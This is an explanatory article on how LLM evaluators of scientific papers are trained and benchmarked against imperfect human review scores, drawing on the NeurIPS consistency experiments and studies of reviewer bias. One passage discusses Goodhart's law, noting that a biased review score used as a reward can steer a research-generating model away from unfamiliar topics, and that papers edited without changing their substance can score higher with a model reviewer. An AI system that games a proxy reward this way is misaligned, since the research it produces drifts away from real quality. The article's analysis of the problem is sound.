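# What language models should be aligned to when human judgments of scientific quality are imperfect

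## What it means to align a language model to judgments of science

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now score scientific papers, write reviews of them and rank ideas for new research. Aligning such a model to judgments of science means training or testing it against a chosen standard of good work. Developers mostly use the scores and comments that researchers give each other's papers. But reviewers' judgments differ considerably, and reviewers share some biases. This raises the question of what other standards a model could be aligned to, and whether any would be better.

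In peer review, researchers check each other's work before a journal or conference publishes it. An editor, or an area chair at a conference, has a few researchers in the field read the submitted manuscript. They write reports and usually recommend acceptance or rejection. At many AI conferences they also give a score, for instance from 1 to 10. The authors may reply in a rebuttal before the editor or chair decides. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, lists the purposes of peer review as validating methods, catching mistakes and misconduct, and judging originality, all fairly and on time. Review outcomes also affect who gets hired, promoted and funded.

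A review score is closer to a forecast than to a measurement, because reviewers do not normally rerun the study. Boudreau (2026) points out in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that they judge plausibility, rigour and coherence from indirect signs such as the choice of methods. Even the correctness of a result often becomes clear only later, when others try to replicate it or build on it.

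Here, an LLM evaluator means a large language model that scores, ranks or criticises scientific papers or research ideas. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated reviewing has expanded. Early programs predicted acceptance from a paper's abstract and metadata, or estimated its scores. Around 2023, models began to read whole manuscripts and write complete reviews. Some developers prompt a general-purpose model. Others fine-tune one, which means continuing its training on specialised material, such as the 79,000 expert reviews used for OpenReviewer. Others divide the job among several copies of a model, so that one criticises the experiments while another looks at clarity.

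Evaluators can also act as reward models, programs whose scores steer the training or search of another system. Wu and colleagues describe one such evaluator, CycleReviewer, which was trained to imitate human evaluation scores. Its scores then served as the reward for CycleResearcher, a model that writes manuscripts. Any fault in an evaluator used this way affects which research gets written as well as which gets praised.

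### Where the target enters

The target is the signal that developers train an evaluator to reproduce, or test it against. A label is one recorded instance of the target, such as one reviewer's score for one paper. People use targets to train evaluators, to benchmark them, and to judge tools that are already in use.

A model learns to produce the labels it is trained on. To train a reviewing agent, *ProReviewer* (2026) collected official reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, along with ratings from 1 to 10 and the reviewers' stated confidence. Because ICLR lets authors revise their papers during the rebuttal, *ProReviewer* matched each initial submission with its initial scores. A larger model then reconstructed a reviewing process that could have led to each human review, and the agent was trained on these reconstructions.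 The matching ensures that each label belongs to the right version of the paper, but not that the reviewer judged the paper correctly.

*AlphaResearch* (2025) trained a reward model on the same kind of label, ICLR review records from 2017 to 2024, and used it to score newly generated research ideas. On a sample of ICLR 2025 records, the model was more accurate than three researchers with relevant backgrounds, who reached 65.0%. Accuracy here means agreement with the conference's record, so the test counted the researchers as wrong whenever they disagreed with the ICLR reviewers.

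A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases, each with an answer. These answers are called the ground truth, which means only that the test treats them as correct. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) calls reviewers' scores "human ground-truth baselines". It reports that language models gave mean scores of 7.5 to 9.0 where the human medians lay between 3 and 7, and describes this as inflation. That may well be right, but the numbers alone show only that the models scored higher than the reviewers. The models count as wrong because the study takes the reviewers' scores as ground truth. *AppliedScientist* (2026) presents a system in which an AI reviewer drives the revision of papers. The paper tests this reviewer by comparing it with the average human rating and by counting how often it reaches the venue's accept-or-reject decision. According to Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits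 and opportunities of AI reviewers*, most evaluations of AI reviewers have measured this kind of agreement with human ratings or decisions. They object that two reviews can make the same recommendation while naming entirely different problems.

Once a reviewing tool is in use, someone has to evaluate it. According to *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), the makers of CSPaper, a deployed reviewing tool, rely on normalised mean absolute error, the average distance between the tool's scores and the human ones, rescaled so that different scoring ranges can be compared. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of the AAAI-26 conference, whose AI reviews contained no scores, surveyed authors and committee members instead.

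Agreement with humans is an awkward standard because it depends on the venue. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that both AI and human reviewers overlapped substantially less with human reviews at the journal *Nature Communications* than at ICLR. The same tool could therefore look worse at *Nature Communications* than at ICLR.

### Noise and bias

Latent quality is the scientific worth that a label is supposed to measure. Nobody observes it directly. Boudreau writes the evaluation that reviewer *i* gives to submission *j* as

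evaluation(i, j) = g(Q(j), A(j), R(i), S) + ε(i, j)

where Q stands for the submission's attributes and merit, A for its authors, R for the reviewer's expertise and outlook, and S for the rules of the review system. The function g is unknown, and ε is whatever idiosyncratic variation remains. Someone who wants to know Q receives it already mixed with everything else.

To see why the mixture matters, suppose a paper is worth exactly 6 out of 10. Each reviewer makes a personal error, typically 1.5 points in either direction. Every reviewer also takes off one point, without noticing, because the topic is unfamiliar. Each score is then 6 − 1 + e, where e is that reviewer's personal error. Three reviewers might give 4, 7 and 4.

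The scatter is noise, which is error that varies from judge to judge and shrinks when many independent judgments are averaged. The penalty is bias, which is error that the judges share and that averaging does not remove. The typical error due to scatter falls from 1.5 points with one reviewer to 0.5 with nine and 0.15 with a hundred, so the average converges on 5. The expected squared error with n reviewers is 1 + 2.25/n, where the 1 is the squared bias and stays the same however many reviewers are added. The total is 3.25 for one reviewer, 1.25 for nine and about 1.02 for a hundred.

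Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, divide error in human judgment the same way, into noise and bias, and peer review has both. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a mean agreement between journal reviewers of about 0.17 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also cite a study of a computer science conference whose reviewers could see the authors' names. The odds of a recommendation to accept were 1.63 times as high for papers by famous authors, and 2.10 times as high for papers from prestigious companies. Averaging the judgments of more such reviewers would have reduced the noise but left this bias in place.

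A model can learn the penalty without the scatter. If developers train it to minimise squared error over thousands of papers, it does best by predicting the average score for each kind of paper, so training averages out the scatter even when each paper has only one review. In the invented case, the model predicts 5 every time. Myers, a psychologist, makes the same point about algorithms that predict criminal risk, which may have very little noise and still be racially biased because they are based on racially biased crime records.

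The benchmark makes this worse if its ground truth is the average of a hundred reviewers, because a model that answers 5 is then almost perfect, while one that answers 6, the paper's true value, is a full point off. The benchmark also ranks a paper on a familiar topic that is worth only 5.5 above this one.

Reliability and validity are two standards from measurement theory, the branch of social science that studies how to measure abstract things. Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgments of the same work agree, and validity is how far a judgment measures what it is meant to measure. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) connect random error with reliability and systematic error with validity. The hundred-reviewer average is highly reliable, since another hundred reviewers would also arrive at about 5, but a systematic error of one point makes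 it invalid.

Chehbouni and colleagues write about LLM judges in general. Researchers have mostly defended such judges by showing that their scores correlate with human scores. This argument, called convergent validity, works only if someone has already validated the human scores, and Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that anyone has, even for tasks as simple as grading summaries.

The invented example assumes that the paper deserved a 6. Lee, Sugimoto and colleagues (2013) observe in *Bias in peer review* that the notion of bias rests on an implicit ideal. A reader who thinks that work on unfamiliar topics really is worth less to its field would say that the paper deserved a 5 and that the score was not biased. What looks like noise may also be something else. Boudreau argues that disagreement among reviewers may be systematic, because experts with different training notice different attributes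 of the same submission. Perhaps the reviewer who gave a 7 understood the method and the two who gave a 4 knew the data. Averaging their scores to 5 would then discard the most useful information they had provided.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is an observable signal, such as a citation count or a review score, that someone uses in place of latent quality. A proxy's faults matter more once people or models optimise it, because it then tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry on open scholarship, gives the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

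In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) formalise Goodhart's law mathematically. They write the true goal as G = M + ξ, where M is the measure and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. They model optimisation by keeping only the cases where M exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold step by step. The effect on G depends on the distribution of ξ, above all on its tail, meaning how often very large values occur.

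For papers, M is the score and G is the quality. A very high score still means a good paper if the two never differ by much, but if a few papers score enormously well for reasons unrelated to merit, those papers gradually fill the top of the list. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation does not help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. A follow-up, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), also sets out the conditions for a harmless case, in which the measure stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum. Optimising for an imperfect target is therefore not necessarily harmful, and the size of rare errors can matter more than that of typical ones.

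When people read the scores, the one-point penalty makes papers on unfamiliar topics look slightly worse than they are. When the scores are used to reward a system that generates research, even this small penalty can train it to avoid those topics altogether.

Human authors respond to incentives too. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) expects them to shift effort towards whatever an AI reviewer can detect and away from work it cannot, such as building stronger theory. Hullman raises this against *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), which requires any automated review to resist gaming, and argues that no reviewer relying on proxies can meet a strong version of that requirement. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Baumann and colleagues ask only that a system not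 be "trivially manipulable".

### Three questions behind the word "quality"

Anyone who builds a benchmark on average ICLR ratings assumes answers to three questions: what quality is (whatever the reviewers had in mind), who is entitled to judge it (the few people the conference assigned), and which measurable signal stands in for it (a number from 1 to 10). The label "ground truth" covers all three answers, but the questions are easier to argue about separately.

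*Co-existing Notions of Research Quality* (Langfeldt, Nedeva and colleagues, 2019) finds three recurring attributes of research quality in the literature: originality, plausibility, and value or usefulness. Each can mean different things in different fields. Experimental scientists, for example, care about replicability, while engineers sometimes count successful industrial use as evidence of reliability. *The plurality and contexts of research quality notions* (Langfeldt and Steffy, 2025) criticizes policy for often treating research quality as a single thing. Hullman wants developers to name something narrower than "scientific quality", such as the soundness of an idea.

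Who should judge scientific quality is a separate question from which criteria to use. Two people can agree that usefulness matters most and still disagree about whether reviewers or eventual users should decide what is useful. Langfeldt and colleagues contrast specialists, who judge the substance of work in their own field, with funders, administrators and other informed outsiders, whose standards may turn into proxies such as a journal's reputation.

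The choice of signal comes only after that. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate debates about what a concept means from debates about how to measure it, partly so that people who do not build measuring instruments can join the debates about meaning. The separation also makes it clearer what an objection applies to. Someone who distrusts the 1-to-10 number may still trust the reviewers and prefer to read their comments.

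The candidates for a target answer these questions in different ways:

- A model could reproduce the scores or decisions of human reviewers.
- Specialists could rate each criticism in a review separately, and the model would aim for criticisms that they find correct, important and well supported.
- Authors and editors could judge which reviews they prefer.
- Citations could stand in for the verdict of the research community, and developers have already trained models on them.
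- For a research idea, someone could carry out the project and score the results.
- One researcher's own taste could be the thing to copy.
- Errors already known to exist in papers could serve as an answer key.
- A model could earn its reward for checking claims and producing verified evidence, whatever score the reviewers gave.
- There may be no single quality to aim at, in which case developers would have to say which quality they mean, and for what decision, before choosing any target.

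## How much human verdicts vary: the NeurIPS two-committee experiments

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees to see how often they would agree. Both times, each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) counts these as the only direct measurements of how much an accept-or-reject decision depends on who reviews the paper.

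Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran in 2014 as programme chairs. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions, four of which later dropped out. They split the reviewers at random into two committees and divided the area chairs by hand to give both committees the necessary expertise. Authors wrote a separate rebuttal for each committee, and the conference took any paper that either committee accepted. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger version from 2021, with 882 papers.

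| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Acceptances that the other committee did not share | 43 of 87 (49.4%) | 203 of 401 (50.6%) |
| Disagreement expected by chance, all papers | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Disagreement expected by chance, acceptances only | 73.8% | 77.3% |

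The 580 papers in the 2021 column include 118 that their authors withdrew, so the committees could not disagree on them. Huang calculates that the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

### How 23% and one half fit together

Both percentages describe the same 203 disagreements. The first is their share of all the papers, most of which both committees rejected, and the second is their share of the two committees' acceptances, which are much fewer. If the committees disagree on a share *d* of papers and each accepts a share *a*, each would reject a share *d*/(2*a*) of the papers the other accepted, because every disagreement involves exactly one acceptance. For 2021 that is 0.230/(2 × 0.227), or 50.6%.

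Before the 2014 results came out, Cortes had predicted disagreement on 25% of papers and Lawrence 20%, so the 25.9% result was not very surprising. The community was surprised that half the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. The formula also suggests that greater selectivity makes a larger share of the accepted list depend on luck if *a* falls faster than *d*. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that making NeurIPS more selective would make it more arbitrary.

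Two committees that accepted papers at random, at the 2021 acceptance rate, would have disagreed on 35.1% of submissions, and each would have rejected 77.3% of the papers the other accepted. The real 2021 committees did clearly better, disagreeing about a third less often. Their decisions had a kappa of about 0.34, compared with about 0.33 in 2014.

The figure of one half is uncertain because it is based only on the accepted papers. For 2014, Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would have accepted between 38% and 64% of those papers. Huang's interval for 2021 is 43% to 55%.

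### Where the disagreement comes from

Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 review score into three parts:

score(i, j) = f(i) + b(j) + ε(i, j)

Here f is the part of the score that all reviewers of paper *i* share, b is the general leniency or harshness of reviewer *j*, and ε is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for ε. Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers therefore helps only a little, and about half of the remaining variance comes from individual reviewers' opinions of particular papers. Cortes and Lawrence call f the objective quality of the paper, but f also includes any bias that the reviewers share.

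Even this estimate probably overstates how reliable single reviewers are. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if two single reviews of a paper correlate at r, two averages of k independent reviews each should correlate at kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.50 and three reviewers per committee, the two committees' average scores should have correlated at 0.75, but they correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.586 in 2021. Working backwards from the 2021 figure, Huang gets a correlation between single reviews of only 0.26 with four reviewers per committee, or 0.32 with three.

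A likely reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper and adjust their scores to each other. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found that two reviews of the same ICLR 2025 paper correlated at 0.15 before the rebuttal and discussion and at 0.33 afterwards. They point out that at NeurIPS 2021, discussion barely raised the correlation between the two committees' average scores, from 0.575 to 0.586. So some of the extra agreement that makes a conference's final scores look like cleaner labels than its initial ones may hold only within that committee.

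Grant reviewing shows a similar pattern. Svege, in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders and traced only 3.1% of the disagreement to stable habits of individual reviewers. Most of it depended on the particular application or had no identifiable source. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, if reviewers value different things. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that a single score encourages this kind of disagreement, and propose separate scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality. Krummel (2026), in *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes*, gives their proposal some support. In this small pilot with 162 reviews, reviewers scored a paper's quality and impact separately, and agreed more about quality than about impact.

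### Newer evidence

Nobody appears to have run a third two-committee experiment. The closest study is *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, by Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (*Management Science*, 2025). At least three reviewers who could see the authors' names and three who could not rated each of 530 conference submissions. The two groups' lists of top-rated submissions overlapped by only 40%. Seeing the names could explain some of that difference, so the figure doesn't measure noise alone, but Pleskac calls variability between reviewers "by far the strongest effect we saw" (INFORMS, *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?*, 2025).

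The other recent results are simulations. Huang fitted a statistical model to the final scores of 35,617 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, then simulated two committees for each paper that had received a decision. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over the years. This is probably a little low, because when Huang checked the model against the 2021 experiment, assuming four reviewers per paper, it gave 21.9%, while the real committees had disagreed on 26.6%.

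Arbuzov and colleagues instead used first-round ICLR ratings, given before any discussion, and assumed that the conference accepts the top 32% of papers by average rating. In their simulation, a rerun with new reviewers accepted 56% of the same papers in 2023 and 47% in 2027, compared with 32% by chance. They attribute most of the 2027 drop to fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale. The two simulations conflict less than they seem to, because Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in ICLR's final ratings, and the decline appears only in the ratings given before discussion.

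None of this overturns the NeurIPS results. If anything, first-round ratings from a very large conference now predict what a second set of reviewers would think less well than they did a few years ago.

### Did the committees pick the right papers?

Two committees could agree completely and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that accept the papers with the most references. *APRES* (2026), which presents an AI system for revising and evaluating papers, uses the NeurIPS disagreement rates of 23% and 25.9% as its human benchmark and reports that LLM evaluators can be significantly more consistent. This is evidence that the evaluators are reliable, but it doesn't show that their judgments are correct, because a program that counted references would also be more consistent than the committees.

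To gauge whether the 2014 decisions were correct, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how many citations the papers had seven years later. They compared each paper's average score, adjusted for harsh and lenient reviewers, with the logarithm of its citation count, so that a few highly cited papers wouldn't dominate the result. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.051 with a standard error of 0.049, so there was no detectable relationship. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

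That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Accepted papers mostly have high scores, and a correlation tends to shrink when one variable covers a narrow range, so scores could partly predict impact even if these data don't show it. Cortes and Lawrence also found no trace of 584 rejected papers, and some of the other rejected papers may have changed a lot before they appeared elsewhere. Citations are also an imperfect proxy for impact.

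Still, other parts of the reviews correlated better than the overall score with citations of the same accepted papers. Answers to a yes-or-no question about potential impact correlated with citations at 0.16, and reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated at 0.25, perhaps because clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and also attract more citations. A developer who trains a model on the overall score is thus using the part of the 2014 review form that correlated least with accepted papers' later citations. The most cited of the rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

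### Two experiments on bias

The NeurIPS experiments measure noise but cannot detect a bias that both committees share, because the organisers drew both from the same pool of reviewers. If every reviewer marked down unfamiliar topics, the two committees would reject the same papers on those topics, and this would count as agreement. Detecting a shared bias requires an experiment that keeps the paper the same and changes something that should not affect the verdict.

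In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split the reviewers at a web search and data mining conference into a single-blind half, who could see the authors' names and affiliations, and a double-blind half, who could not. Nearly all of the 500 papers got two reviews from each half. Tomkins and colleagues used the double-blind reviews to estimate each paper's quality, then tested whether the single-blind reviewers favoured certain authors more than this estimate would predict.

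In this experiment, having a famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63, coming from a top university by 1.58, and coming from a top company by 2.10. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite the figures for famous authors and top companies. If a paper would otherwise have a 25% chance of a positive recommendation, multiplying its odds by 2.10 raises that to about 41%.

Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, found a weakness in the statistics. Two double-blind reviews give a rough estimate of a paper's quality, and at this conference they correlated at only 0.38. If famous authors write better papers on average, the reviews will miss part of that advantage, which can then show up in the test as favouritism. In simulations without any bias, a test designed to give false positives at most 5% of the time could give them half the time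 or more. They say that the test could have produced the original finding without any bias, not that the finding is wrong.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoids this objection because it used a single manuscript. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university who had 42 citations. A finance journal sent the manuscript out for review, and the reviewers saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. The main comparison covers reviewers who had agreed to review it before they saw any name.

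| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua (early-career) | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions. Each row averages about a hundred reports, far more than any real paper gets, and there is still a 43-point gap between the two names. A hundred reviewers would have reached a stable verdict under either name, but the manuscript was the same, so at least one of those verdicts must have been wrong.

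The gap will not be the same size for ordinary papers, since the experiment used one finance manuscript and an extreme contrast in fame. The gap also shrinks when reviewers know the author's name before deciding whether to review. Those who accepted an invitation that named Inoua were milder, and their verdicts no longer differed significantly from those of reviewers who saw no name.

Hiding authors' names does not remove every disparity in ratings either. In the experiment by Pleskac and colleagues, reviewers who could see names favoured senior coauthors and rated Asian first authors lower than white ones. But male first authors got slightly higher ratings than female ones whether or not reviewers could see names, and the gap was larger when names were hidden.

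### Marking a model against one committee

In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a model that behaved exactly like the second committee would have matched the first committee's decisions on 77% of the papers. A program that rejected every paper would also have matched 77% of them, because the committees accepted only 23%. Accuracy on accept-or-reject decisions therefore means little unless someone also checks which papers the model accepts.

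A model that predicts what most committees would decide could match the first committee's decisions more often than the second committee did, but only up to a point. Suppose that a randomly chosen committee would accept a given paper with probability p. Two committees then disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p), while the best possible prediction is wrong with probability m, the smaller of p and 1 − p. For a disagreement rate of 23%, the average m is lowest if m is the same for every paper, and solving 2m(1 − m) = 0.23 then gives m of about 0.13. Even a model given every paper's exact value of p would therefore disagree with a single committee on at least 13% of papers. If a model agreed with a committee on 95% of papers, the first thing to check would be whether its training data included the decisions.

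Noise of this kind lowers every model's score, but with enough test papers the model that best predicts the typical committee should still score highest. Bias can give the wrong model the highest score. Suppose a benchmark contained Smith and Inoua's manuscript twice, once under each name, with the majority recommendation as the ground truth. The correct answer would be to reject the paper under Inoua's name but not under Smith's. A model that judged both copies alike would get one wrong, while a model that had learned to check the author's name would get both right.

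## Models that match reviewers' scores

The most obvious target for an LLM evaluator is the score that human reviewers gave. A conference deciding on a paper has little other evidence of its quality, because citations take years to accumulate and most papers are never replicated. Review scores are also plentiful, and developers can train on them without first defining quality.

A statistical argument also supports imitation. The invented paper from earlier is worth 6, but reviewers score it at 5 on average, with personal errors of about 1.5 points. A single reviewer's expected squared error is 3.25, of which 1 comes from the shared penalty and 2.25 from noise. A model that has learned to answer 5 has a squared error of 1, so it is more accurate than the typical reviewer even though it learned only from reviewers' scores.

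Real models estimate the reviewers' average from the text with some error. If that error has variance *v* and is unrelated to the shared penalty, the model's expected squared error is 1 + *v*, compared with 1 + 2.25/*n* for the average of *n* reviewers. A model whose estimate is typically one point off (*v* = 1) would be more accurate than one reviewer and slightly more accurate than the average of two, but less accurate than the average of three, whose noise term is 0.75. Conferences usually assign three or four reviewers, so a model can be better than a single reviewer and still worse than the review process. More training data can reduce *v* but not the 1, because the labels all contain the same penalty.

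### Scores and decisions at machine-learning conferences

Most recent comparisons test general-purpose models prompted to write a review, not models trained on scores. By some measures, the best of them already match a human reviewer. *Style over Substance?* (2026) used 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. For each paper, it held out one human reviewer and measured how far that reviewer's score and the model's score were from the mean of the remaining reviewers' scores. On a scale where 1 means no distance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882 and the held-out humans 0.835. GPT-5.5 (0.811) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.791) did worse than the humans.

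But a model can come close to reviewers' scores just by scoring cautiously. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) tested five models on 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review (ARR), the shared reviewing system of the main computational linguistics conferences, where scores run from 1 to 5. The best model's scores differed from the mean human score by 0.70 points on average, while a program that gave every paper a 2.5 was off by 0.64. Since that program doesn't distinguish between papers at all, closeness to the human mean is weak evidence of judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 does distinguish between them to some extent, since it would rank an accepted ICLR paper above a rejected one about 71% of the time.

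Correlation is a fairer test, and the ARR models did less well on it. Two human reviews of the same paper correlated at 0.312. GPT-5.4 reached 0.276, but only when Hatzel and colleagues used the most favourable of five prompts and compared its score with the closest human review. Its average correlation across the prompts was 0.180. The human figure is also uncertain, since only 26 of the rejected papers had more than one review.

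*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compares GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 under the same conditions. Each model reviewed 300 ICLR 2026 submissions once, without web access and with any sign of the conference's decision removed. The submissions were on matched topics, and the conference had accepted 100 as talks ("orals"), accepted 100 as posters and rejected 100. The training data of all three models ended before the submission period, so the models were unlikely to have seen the papers.

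| Median rating | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (mean per paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, and none rated orals significantly higher than posters. The human ratings did separate orals from posters, but the conference chose the orals partly on the basis of those ratings. Each model also gave a single coarse score, while the human ratings were averages of several scores. These differences make it hard to conclude that models can spot weak papers but cannot recognise excellent ones, which would resemble what Cortes and Lawrence found for human reviewers in 2014.

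The same problem affects *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025). Its best system, which merges the reviews of several simulated reviewers, matched the conference's decision on 81.8% of 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions. The average human reviewer matched it on 83.9%, but those reviewers had helped make the decision. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) avoids this by taking its human baseline from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, in which the second committee had no influence on the first. Human accuracy there is about 0.66, with accepted and rejected papers given equal weight. The paper's Automated Reviewer scored 0.691 on papers from before its model's knowledge cutoff and 0.660 on later ones, and neither figure differs significantly from the human one. The two studies also use different samples and measures, so the choice of human baseline is only one cause of the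 gap between 84% and 66%, but it can affect whether a system looks slightly worse than humans or just as good.

Some models fail more plainly, giving good and bad papers nearly the same score. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave clear rejections a mean of 3.4, borderline papers 5.4 and clear accepts 6.8. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, read the text of the same papers and scored every group between 7.0 and 7.2. A developer can correct a model that is uniformly too generous by subtracting a constant from its scores, but that wouldn't widen the gap between these models' scores for good and bad papers.

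### Predicting a score without checking the paper

A model can predict reviewers' verdicts fairly well from signs that have little to do with whether the paper is right. *PaperScorer* (2026) presents a family of models trained on anonymised machine-learning papers and their final accept-or-reject decisions. On ICLR papers, the models' scores follow the reviewers' ratings more closely than those of competing models trained on the reviews themselves. The models work better from images of the pages than from their text, and they lose very little accuracy when the whole paper is shrunk into one image. A model probably couldn't check a proof in such an image. The models' accuracy is close to chance on papers with middling ratings, where a conference would most want help.

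Something similar happens outside machine learning. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) examines 58 journal articles from the University of Sheffield's Information School. Members of the school had rated the articles privately to help decide which to enter in the UK's national research assessment. ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each article 30 times, and their average scores correlated moderately with the members' ratings, whether the models had the full text or only the title and abstract. Langfeldt and colleagues therefore call the scores a guess rather than an evaluation.

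A good guess at reviewers' scores may be useful for sorting many papers. It is least useful for a paper whose experiments don't fully support the claims in its abstract, which is the kind of paper review is meant to catch. Reviewers also rely on indirect signs of quality, and training a model to match their scores doesn't reward it for checking more than they did.

Signs of quality are also easier to change than quality itself. Hatzel and colleagues had a model review papers and revise them in response for ten rounds, but forbade it to change their substance. Afterwards, 36% of the papers scored higher and 22% lower. When they repeated the review on the unedited papers, 27% scored higher and 28% lower. Some of the gain may be deserved, since clearer papers are better, but no human reviewers reread the edited versions.

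### A comparison in the social sciences

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers, mostly in economics and other social sciences, and publishes their evaluations. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Pro the same papers and instructions, once per paper, and compared its ratings with the experts' on a scale from 0 to 100.

On 45 papers, the model's overall rating had a rank correlation of 0.517 with the human mean, while two human evaluators of the same paper correlated at 0.432. Klotzbücher and colleagues warn that this comparison favors the model, because the mean of about two evaluators contains less noise than one evaluator's rating and is therefore easier to correlate with. After correcting for this, they get a correlation of 0.444 for the model, almost the same as the human figure.

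However, the result depends on the type of correlation. Rank correlation uses only the order of the papers, while Pearson correlation also uses the distances between ratings. The Pearson correlation was 0.342 for the model and 0.565 between humans, and nobody has corrected these figures for the model's advantage. The model's figure is probably lower because GPT-5 Pro gave more moderate ratings where humans were very enthusiastic or very harsh. All these figures are rough because there are so few papers, and the 95% interval for the human rank correlation runs from 0.13 to 0.66.

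On some of the seven separate criteria, the human reviewers agreed so little that a model has little to match. On open science, which covers practices such as sharing data, the two humans did not agree at all (−0.033), and the model rated papers 17 points lower than they did. On methods, the two humans' scores correlated at 0.362 with each other, and the model's scores correlated at 0.536 with the humans' mean.

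### Is agreeing as well as humans do enough?

Developers often defend an evaluator by showing that it agrees with humans about as well as humans agree with each other. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaScientist*, make this argument for LLM judges of research proposals. Their system writes such proposals, and nobody had carried them out, so an LLM judge had to score them. Two human experts rated 50 proposals from nine systems, and their ratings correlated at 0.56. Scores from the three best LLM judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. Liu and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are a reasonable proxy for expert assessment.

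The two results aren't directly comparable, even though they look equal. The 0.56 comes from comparing one noisy expert with another, while the judges were compared with an average, which has less noise. A short calculation corrects for this difference.

Suppose that each expert's rating is the sum of a view that experts share, T, and a personal error. Suppose also that the personal errors are equally large and independent of each other and of T. Then:

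1. The correlation between the two experts, 0.56, is the share of the variation in one expert's ratings that comes from T.
2. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of the two experts' average is 2 × 0.56/(1 + 0.56), or 0.72.
3. The average therefore correlates with T at √0.72, or 0.85. This is a ceiling: a judge that reproduced T perfectly would still correlate with the experts' average at only 0.85.
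4. Dividing the judges' correlations by this ceiling gives their correlation with T, which is about 0.60 to 0.70.
5. One expert correlates with T at √0.56, or 0.75.

The same assumptions predict how a third expert would have done in the judges' place.

| Correlation with | One more expert | Three best LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| A single expert | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.52 |
| The average of two experts | 0.63 | 0.51 to 0.59 |
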